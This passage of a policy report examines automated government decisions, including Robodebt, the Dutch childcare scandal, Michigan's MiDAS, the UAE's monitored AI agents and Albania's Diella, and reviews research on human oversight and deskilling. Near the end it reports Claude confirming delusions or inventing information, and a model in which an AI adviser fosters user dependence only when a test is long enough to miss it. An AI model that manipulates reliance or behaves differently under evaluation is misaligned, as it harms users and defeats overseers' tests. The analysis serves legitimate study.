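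The same technology could guide people through complicated procedures, detect manipulation and help them organise. In the districts that the minister wanted to punish, claimants' agents could compare cases and discover that the office was rechecking every claimant. Lazar and Cuéllar think this depends on democratic governments supporting open and decentralised access to the most capable models. Even then, they argue, people must decide for themselves what to debate, what they want and what to choose, because handing these tasks to agents would defeat the point of democracy. These benefits are a forecast, and Kulveit's objection still applies, since the minister's office could probably afford a better agent than the claimants could.

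Open access also has dangers. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers helps criminals as well as the hospital, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore treat each capability differently. Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, which would not spread widely. The people who secure critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Almost everyone would get strategic advice, because the risk of a coup is highest when only one person or group has it.

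Strategic advice is hard to classify, though, because a system that can plan a strike can probably also help plan a coup. If public release proved too dangerous, Davidson and colleagues would still share such a system with AI company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments. Benefit claimants are not on that list, so they would need an opposition party to use the system on their behalf.

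## Have automated public services helped the people they serve?

Advocates of deliberate design expect automation to make public services quicker and fairer, while supporters of restriction expect mistakes on a large scale. Governments have used software to make decisions about benefit claimants for decades, and both sides can point to real cases. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, governments used software to pursue people for money they had supposedly received wrongly, and very often those people had done nothing wrong. Other governments have used equally simple software to give people free school meals or health insurance, or to seal their criminal records.

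### How Robodebt turned lawful benefits into debts

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software to look for benefit claimants who had under-reported their wages, in a scheme publicly known as Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a claimant's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. If that was more than she had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked her to show that she hadn't under-reported, and demanded money back if she couldn't.

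Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July, when the Australian tax year begins, to December, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, reports that she has no income, and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
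|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant, as she didn't claim | $100 |

The software would calculate that she had received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and the department would bill her for $5,850 that she doesn't owe. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many claimants don't. Austaxpolicy, a blog on tax policy, points out that other Australian rules deliberately encouraged claimants to take irregular casual work.

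The burden of proof made the error much harder to correct. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that claimants in effect had to show they had no debt, whereas previously the benefits agency had to show they had one. The software went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging. Some of the 433,000 had probably received too much, but an annual average couldn't show who they were or how much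 they owed.

### Why it took four years to stop

Many claimants who appealed to a tribunal won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with important legal conclusions, and that the department alert its senior staff to them.

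People with more power than the claimants also failed to stop it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people, including a former minister, of corrupt conduct. The government dropped the scheme only after the Solicitor-General, its chief legal adviser, told it in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

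Compensation has taken longer still. In June 2026, Beach (2026) approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, and the judgment's opening keywords include "fiasco in public administration". The settlement adds $475 million to the $112 million the government paid in 2022. Attorney-General Rowland had described it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects payments to people who want an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, which could be 12 years after the first letter.

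Automation let a bad rule that had done little damage for years reach hundreds of thousands of people. The software did what officials wanted, and a clerk with a calculator would have arrived at the same $5,850. But before Robodebt, the department seldom relied on averages, and usually did so with the claimant's agreement. Automation removed most of the investigation that used to follow a mismatch. It also let the department send about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. Having a caseworker sign each letter would have helped only if she'd had the time and authority to ask for evidence beyond the average.

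### Fraud accusations in the Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model took account of whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the staff weren't told why an application had scored highly.

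A small mistake could cost a parent the whole benefit. If she received €8,000 and had to pay €2,000 of the childcare costs herself, but could prove only €1,800 of that payment, the tax authority could demand all €8,000 back. Parents challenged this rule in court, but the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. In 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each of whom can receive at least €30,000.

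The model caused a smaller share of the harm than automation did in Robodebt, and some of the harm would have happened without it. Many parents got into trouble because human investigators suspected their childminding agency and treated all its customers as likely fraudsters. Officials and judges also chose to read the law as all or nothing.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that automatically accused people of fraud. When a claimant's figures didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. It also spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who lost her job halfway through could appear to have worked the whole time. This was the same mistake as Robodebt's, over a shorter period. The penalty was usually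 four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a person accused over $3,000 in benefits could owe $15,000 before interest.

The agency stopped making fully automatic accusations in August 2015, after claimants had sued. Its own review in 2017 found that 85 percent of 40,195 automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not account for all of the difference. An error rate of 44 percent is still indefensible, and experiments on why reviewers miss a machine's errors help explain how it can happen. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a claim by people it had wrongly accused.

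The Michigan figures also show that an office can meet a high overall accuracy target even when most of its fraud accusations are false. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims and accuses 3,000 claimants of fraud, 2,550 of them (85 percent) falsely. If it decides every other claim correctly, its overall accuracy is 97.45 percent, which would meet the target of over 97 percent that Ilves and colleagues suggest for a benefits agent.

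### Three services that give people something

Pennsylvania began sealing some criminal records automatically in June 2019 under its Clean Slate law. Court computers search for cases that qualify, such as charges that didn't lead to a conviction and certain old, minor convictions. After the state police check these cases, the courts hide them from most employers and landlords, though the police can still see them. In about a year the courts sealed more than 30 million cases, many of them for very minor offences, and over a million people benefited.

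Most of these people probably wouldn't have applied. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2020) studied Michigan at a time when people had to petition a court to clear a conviction. Only 6.5 percent of those who qualified did so within five years of becoming eligible. People may not have known they qualified, or the paperwork may have put them off.

It is less certain that a sealed record improves someone's life. Prescott and Starr found that wages rose by over 20 percent within a year of clearing a record, but people who take the trouble to petition may be about to do better anyway. *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) studied several laws that remove existing records and found no improvement in employment on average. The exception was gig work, where companies often check for a record but don't ask about previous jobs.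 The researchers suggest that a record does most of its damage early and that removing it later doesn't undo this. Automation greatly increased the number of people who had their records cleared, but clearing a record may help their careers less than supporters hoped.

American schools use a similar method to enrol children for free meals. They compare their lists of pupils with the records of families who receive federal food aid. A child who appears in both gets free meals without her parents filling in a form, though they can decline. Federal rules set states a target of matching 95 percent of children in these families. A state that meets the target can still miss some children, perhaps because two offices spell a name differently, but their parents can apply in the ordinary way. A high match rate is good evidence that automation reduces paperwork, but little evidence that children eat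 better, since some of them would have enrolled anyway.

The best evidence comes from health insurance. For several years, Massachusetts automatically assigned a plan to people on very low incomes who qualified for free cover but did not choose one. In 2010 it stopped, so people it had already found eligible had to choose a plan themselves to get cover. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that this small step reduced enrolment by 33 percent. The people who went without cover as a result were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

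This is stronger evidence than the Pennsylvania figures because the change let the researchers isolate the effect of one automatic step. But it only shows an effect on enrolment, and a healthy 25-year-old who doesn't know she has insurance may get little out of it.

The three services used information the government already had so that people didn't have to apply. They support Ilves and colleagues' proposal that services should approach people who haven't applied. But none of them needed an AI agent, so they are hardly evidence for giving one a mandate.

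### Is it safer to automate grants than demands?

The six cases suggest a simple rule, which is to let machines give things to people but not take things away.

| Case | What the software did | Main error | How people could object | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Calculated debts | Treated uneven income as even | Find old payslips or appeal | Government dropped it after legal advice |
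| Dutch childcare allowance, model used from 2013 | Chose applications to check | Singled out people without Dutch nationality | Go to court, where parents lost until 2019 | Scandal and parliamentary inquiry |
| MiDAS fraud findings, 2013–2015 | Accused people and set penalties | 85 percent of automatic findings wrong | Answer a questionnaire or appeal | Agency stopped it after a lawsuit |
| Pennsylvania records, since 2019 | Finds records to seal | Can miss records that qualify | Petition a court | Still running |
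| School meals, nationwide since the 2000s | Enrols children | Can miss children who qualify | Apply on a form | Still running |
| Massachusetts insurance, until 2010 | Assigned a health plan | Could enrol people who gained little | Choose a different plan | State ended it |

The difference is justified. When Pennsylvania's computers miss a record, the person is no worse off than before and can still petition. But a person whom MiDAS wrongly accused lost money that she had perhaps already spent on rent, and the penalty multiplied the loss. People fighting an accusation also tend to be short of money and time. In all three failures, the government treated its own figures or suspicions as correct until the person proved otherwise.

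But six well-known cases are a weak basis for a general rule. Courts and journalists are more likely to notice a family with a debt of €8,000 than a family that never learned it qualified for free meals, so systems may fail to grant benefits much more often than the record shows. How long a system lasts doesn't show whether it helped people either, since Massachusetts ended a scheme that did, while Australia kept Robodebt through years of lost appeals.

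Software that only grants help can also do serious harm when it grants too little to people who depend on it, such as an 85-year-old who can't wash alone. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a November 2026 warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity about the tool that decides how much home care an older person gets. According to the centre, the tool regularly underestimates people's needs, and assessors may not correct its mistakes.

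The Dutch affair blurs the distinction in another way, because harsh rules for keeping a generous advance payment turned it into a debt. The same could happen if a benefits agent pays claims within five days and checks them later. When an office automates payments, it also has to decide who bears the cost of overpayments.

A person's situation until somebody corrects the error seems to matter more than whether the software gives or takes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials not start or continue collecting a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. With that protection, the woman with the $5,850 bill would have kept her money during the appeal. An office could likewise let software extend someone's home care but require a person to approve any reduction. The evidence supports this narrower rule better than it supports "automate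 only grants".

### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

Most of these systems followed fixed rules. In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a much more ambitious plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. He described AI as an "executive partner" that would carry out sequences of actions without human intervention.

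The first agents look more modest. The National describes four, for purchasing, tax auditing, dealing with the public and technical support. Most of them help staff work faster, for example by checking data for tax auditors or finding information for staff who answer the public's questions, so they sit mostly at the advice end of the scale from advice to mandate. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy of Reem Finance says that 50 percent is achievable if it includes services in which AI merely assists. Whether the government meets its target will therefore depend heavily on whether it counts those services.

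Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* describes how the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, expects to supervise the agents. Every agent must connect to a "control tower", a central system that logs its actions and how it arrived at them. People and other AI systems continuously audit the agents to check whether any has exceeded its authority. If an agent harms someone, the institution that deployed it is responsible. These measures resemble the register and the legal responsibility that Ilves and colleagues ask for. The log lets the government see what its agents do, but how useful it is to the people affected depends on how appeals work.

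Al Olama also says the government has sorted its services by risk. It can tolerate some use of AI in about 70 percent of them. In the other 30 percent, he says, the risk of a mistake is too high, and "we're not even looking at them". He calls any decision by an agent that affects someone's livelihood "a red line".

Sorting services this way is sensible and answers part of the case for restriction, but the line may be hard to maintain. An agent that only selects a shopkeeper's accounts for audit hasn't decided anything about her livelihood, but a long and mistaken audit could close the shop. The Dutch model also only chose cases for people to check, so a red line that covers only final decisions would have allowed it.

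The government has since added to its targets. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the Cabinet approved a strategy in November 2026 and that 17 companies and organisations have joined the programme as partners. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time for government operations by at least half and improve the "quality and accuracy" of the government's work by 90 percent. Nobody can check the last target until the government defines it. An office that gets 90 percent of its decisions right can't get 90 percent more right. It could reduce its errors by 90 percent, from 10 in every 100 decisions to 1, but it would first have to know how many errors it makes.

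All these figures are government plans, and the risk sorting gives some idea of how cautious the government is, but neither shows whether anyone's application has gone better. Al Olama says the government will judge the programme by people's quality of life and not only by savings. That would be a better measure than the number of agents, if the government publishes results that outsiders can examine.

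### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella, responsible for public procurement. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, he promised that public tenders would be "100%" free of corruption. The argument for Diella was that software has no relatives to favour. Rama also said at the time that the government wasn't handing over final decisions, but many reports of an "AI minister" omitted this.

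Within months, anti-corruption prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella placed under house arrest. They accuse both women of belonging to a criminal group that rigged tenders. Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI* reported in March 2026 that the deputy had left house arrest. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reported that by November the former director had to report regularly to the prosecutors, and both women still faced the charges. The reports mention no verdict on these allegations.

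The charges concern tenders that people allegedly manipulated, so they aren't evidence that Diella favoured anyone. They are relevant because whoever writes a tender's criteria can decide the winner before any software compares the bids. If a contract requires experience that only one company has, even software that can't be bribed will select that company. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that in a system without integrity, AI may become a black box that concentrates power.

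By November 2026 the government was promising much less. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that, when the government introduced a new model for central purchasing, it said technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions. Rama said the country was ready to start work on its new electronic procurement system. He said Diella would gather a company's documents from more than 40 public registers and help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. He spoke of almost all of this in the future tense. According to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister had also treated AI in procurement as still to come, with the following autumn as the aim.

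More than a year after Rama presented Diella, there is no result to judge. Rama's figures on procurement show that only 2.4 percent of Albania's procedures in the previous year involved direct negotiation without a published notice, compared with 31 percent in 2012. In 2025, 23 percent of contracts attracted a single bid, against 32.3 percent in the EU. The decline in direct negotiation began long before Diella existed, so it doesn't show Diella's effect, but the figures would make a useful baseline. If both prices and the share of single-bid contracts fall after the new system starts, that would be some evidence that it works.

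### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers can't evaluate automated systems they don't know about, so they would first need a public list of them. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review by Australia's information regulator of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they do so, more than two years after the royal commission on Robodebt asked for plain public explanations.

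A government could test an automated service by introducing it in stages, in random order. Suppose a country has 60 benefits offices. Twenty start using the software this year, another twenty get the same amount of money to hire caseworkers, and the last twenty carry on as before. Because chance decides which office gets what, later differences between the groups are probably due to the software or the extra staff. The second group is important because almost any service improves with more money. A fourth group could try simpler rules, which might remove the need for either the software or extra staff.

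Experienced officials from outside these offices would then decide a random sample of the cases again, without knowing the original decisions. The sample has to include people the office paid, people it refused, and eligible people who never applied, since a system that discourages applications can look very accurate. To distinguish an error rate of 3 percent from one of 2 percent with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 3,800 cases in each group. In practice they would need more, because cases from the same office tend to be similar, and still more to study a small group such as claimants with irregular incomes.

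The results of a trial should separate wrongful payments from wrongful refusals and false accusations, and record how each error affected the person. They should also cover several years. When Trelleborg's payments of financial aid fell, nobody could tell whether claimants had found work or given up, which following them in a trial could show. The office should agree beforehand on the error rate at which it would stop the trial, and keep enough caseworkers to handle the claims if it does.

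Such a trial would cost far less than Robodebt did, and the Emirates could still run one by choosing at random which offices get their agents first. If the software wrongly refused fewer people than equally well-funded caseworkers did, both overall and among people with irregular incomes, those who want to restrict automation would have to rely on the value of a human hearing and the difficulty of reversing automation. If the caseworkers or the simpler rules did just as well, an office could get most of the promised benefit without handing decisions to software.

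## Can people supervise decisions that machines make?

A trial that compares software with caseworkers leaves out a very common arrangement, in which software proposes a decision and a person checks it. Supporters of restriction need this checking to work, and so do Ilves and colleagues, who propose agents that would refer unusual cases to officials. But Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had played some part in them. Reviewers may miss errors from the start, or they may gradually lose the skill or independence to disagree with the machine.

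### How many errors reviewers can catch

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the product of three numbers:

share caught = share of decisions reviewed × chance that a reviewer spots an error × how much better than random the selection is

Suppose software makes 10,000 benefit decisions a day and gets 200 of them wrong. Officials review 1,000 of the decisions and catch 60 percent of the errors in those cases. If they pick cases at random, they will review about 20 errors and catch 12, or 6 percent of the total. If they pick cases that contain three times as many errors as a random sample, they will review about 60 errors and catch 36, or 18 percent.

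Reviewers also reverse decisions that were right. The last column assumes that they do this to 2 percent of the correct decisions they see.

| What officials review | Errors among them | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random cases | 20 | 12 (6 percent) | 20 |
| 1,000 cases, selection three times better | 60 | 36 (18 percent) | 19 |
| 1,000 cases, perfect selection | 200 | 120 (60 percent) | 16 |
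| All 10,000 cases | 200 | 120 (60 percent) | 196 |

In this example, checking every decision increases the number of errors, because officials correct 120 and introduce 196. Unless they choose well which cases to review, officials introduce more errors than they correct once they reverse more than about 1.2 percent of correct decisions. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious. But if officials review only refusals, a wrong reversal costs the office money, while a right one restores income that someone was entitled to. This is another reason to require human review of refusals and let software grant claims on its own.

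Choosing the right cases to review saves a lot of work. To catch 36 errors by random checks, officials would have to review 3,000 cases a day instead of 1,000, which would take another 1,000 hours at half an hour per case. But reviewing the cases where the software is least certain, which is the obvious method, finds only the kinds of error its designers anticipated. Robodebt's averaging produced an exact figure every time, so nothing would have marked those debts as doubtful.

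### Automation bias and bad corrections

The 60 percent in the example is an assumption, and there is good reason to fear that the real figure is often lower. People who work with automated systems tend to defer to them and check less for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can cause errors of omission, as when a caseworker doesn't ask for a missing payslip because the software gave no warning. It can also cause errors of commission, as when she refuses a claim on the software's advice even though the payslip in front of her shows that the advice is wrong.

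Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared this research with what governments expect of reviewers. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining the term. Green concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot do what any of these policies ask.

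Some of his evidence comes from real public services. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, usually for the worse. A policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges following the software would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe. So reviewers can trust a machine too much in one job and too little in another, and telling them to be more sceptical would help only in the first.

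Green also reports a case in which supervision worked better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software predicts which children the authorities are likely to remove from home because of neglect or abuse, and staff decide which reports to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the software's errors, possibly because they had details of the report as well as the software's score.

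Green's larger worry is that a nominal reviewer makes a bad system seem acceptable. An agency can defend faulty software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can supervise it, before the public decides whether to approve it. Agencies should bear that burden of proof. His survey predates today's AI agents, but an agent that works through hundreds of steps is probably no easier to check than a single risk score.

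### When a person adds something

The evidence is less gloomy for tasks that people do well themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement, but it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That loss was 0.27 where participants chose between fixed options, as an official does when she grants or refuses a claim.

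The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and equally accurate AI, illustrate this.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
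|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 73 percent | 81 percent | 90 percent |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 73 percent | 55 percent | 69 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who are barely better than chance at detecting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

This weakens the case for human review as a long-term safeguard, because review works best while the machine is worse at the task than the reviewer. Many systems have improved greatly since 2023, so a reviewer who helped then may now make the results worse on the same task. However, results varied widely around the averages, and laboratory tasks may not resemble an office where a claimant can telephone and explain. The experiments also measured accuracy on the whole task, whereas an office may reasonably accept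 slightly lower average accuracy if its reviewers catch the few errors that would ruin someone.

Explaining the software's reasoning is a popular remedy, with mixed results. ZEW describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. It may be more promising to divide the work so that the machine does only the parts it does better. But only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed had assigned separate parts in advance, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

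### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers are also supposed to stop discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources chose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

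Some of the professionals decided without a model. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality, or a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the biased one. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the biased one. Yet they followed neither model closely, choosing an applicant graded two points higher than the other only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Still, a small influence in the same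 direction on every choice was enough to produce discrimination.

The pay scheme makes this result harder to interpret. The biased models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (over 91 percent against under 85), and most participants would have earned more by following either kind, so resisting the biased advice meant giving up money. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers won't correct a bias that suits their employer, but much weaker evidence about whether they would catch mistakes that cost the employer money.

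*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports much greater obedience. One possible reason for such differences is how much else people can base their decisions on. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. Advice can easily sway a choice between equally qualified candidates. The European professionals could compare applicants' education, income and interview scores, and they had preferences of their own.

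### Do doctors get worse at working without AI?

A skilled reviewer may lose that skill over time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres then used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from before and after the doctors had become used to it.

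In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. That is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000, with a margin of error from 16 to 105. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

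The later group of patients, however, was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, warns in her review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the groups probably differed in other ways. She also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

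In comments to The Hospitalist, the researchers said the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This is weak evidence that AI caused the fall. The best doctors may have had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

The study period was also too short to show whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. Three months is a short time to forget something one has done for 28 years, and according to Scientific American, the researchers mention lower motivation and focus. Poor attention might recover within days of switching the AI off, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain.

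This doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they didn't. A hospital where the AI always works might well gain overall. Patients are at risk when the AI fails, or when a doctor needs to notice something it missed. A benefits office has the same problem if it counts on its remaining caseworkers to take over when it stops the software.

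### Deference in ordinary conversations

People also delegate judgments that no employer has asked them to. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who work at Anthropic, and their colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, some users asked Claude to write romantic messages for them and apparently sent them unchanged.

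Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

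Most of these figures measure potential harm. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that someone regretted an action appeared in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret taking advice won't tell the chatbot.

Another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether people were becoming worse at judging for themselves over time. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who sends feedback. Users also rated these conversations more favorably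 than average, which is worrying if companies use such ratings to train their models.

This study covers consumers asking for help with their own lives, so it can't show how officials treat a machine's proposals. It does suggest that people defer most when there is no clear right answer. An official can more easily check whether a sum is correct than whether a parent is fit to keep a child.

### Two models of growing dependence

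No experiment has yet followed reviewers for long enough to show where dependence ends, so two papers from 2026 use mathematics to explore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes after every message:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message encourages reliance. Suppose someone follows the advice 10 percent of the time, δ is 0.05, and η is 0.1 for every message. After one message, reliance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18.5 percent. After ten messages it is about 56 percent, and with more it levels off at two-thirds.

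Oberman then assumes that the adviser earns a reward for the person's approval in each round. Encouraging reliance sacrifices some reward now for more later, so the adviser benefits only if enough rounds remain. In his worked example, the adviser's best strategy is to give plain answers in sessions of 15 rounds and to encourage reliance in sessions of 16. A safety test of 15 rounds would therefore miss this behavior. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much control the person loses from then on.

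Oberman's model assumes that reliance grows, so it can't show that this happens. It does explain when an adviser would profit from encouraging reliance. That incentive could also exist in a benefits office if the software supplier judges its product by how often officials accept its proposals. Oberman measures power by what a person could still secure if the adviser turned against them, so following even excellent advice counts as a loss of power. He also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plan, as a good reviewer should. A caseworker does this by reading the software's reasons and then telephoning the employer.

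Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people's skill changes when they can delegate to a machine. They assume that people learn by practising, forget when they delegate, and delegate more when the machine is better than they are and when others delegate too. They put human skill and the machine's ability on scales from 0 to 1. In their simulations, skill stays above 0.8 as long as the machine's ability is below 0.8. Skill drops to 0.59 when the machine's ability is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.9, and to almost zero at 0.95. The drop is abrupt because people who delegate lose skill, which widens the machine's advantage and leads them to delegate more.

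The collapse is also nearly permanent because, in the model, the rate of learning depends on skill multiplied by the room left for improvement. Someone with a skill of 0.05 therefore learns less than a quarter as fast as someone with a skill of 0.5. Real beginners often improve fastest. If that is true of casework, an office could retrain people much more easily than the model implies.

The threshold's estimated value, about 0.85, deserves little weight. It comes from simulations by Park and colleagues, and it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the model's other settings. Their equations alone put the threshold at 1, and random variation between individuals lowers it. They set the speed of forgetting partly from the Polish colonoscopy results, so the model isn't independent evidence for those results. Their main test fits the equations to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, with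 internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but many other things changed in schools as the internet spread.

They also estimate the machine's ability from exam and programming scores, and by that measure GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023. An exam score is a poor measure of a whole job, though, and if the measure were right, researchers should be able to find professions where skill is already collapsing.

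Their most useful result is that requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than the baseline. That figure rests on the same assumptions, but the remedy takes little enough staff time that an office could try it without settling them. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, caseworkers would decide 20,000 by hand. At half an hour each, this would take 10,000 hours, or about seven full-time caseworkers. The office could also compare these decisions with the software's to help estimate how often the software is wrong.

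### Which decisions people can supervise

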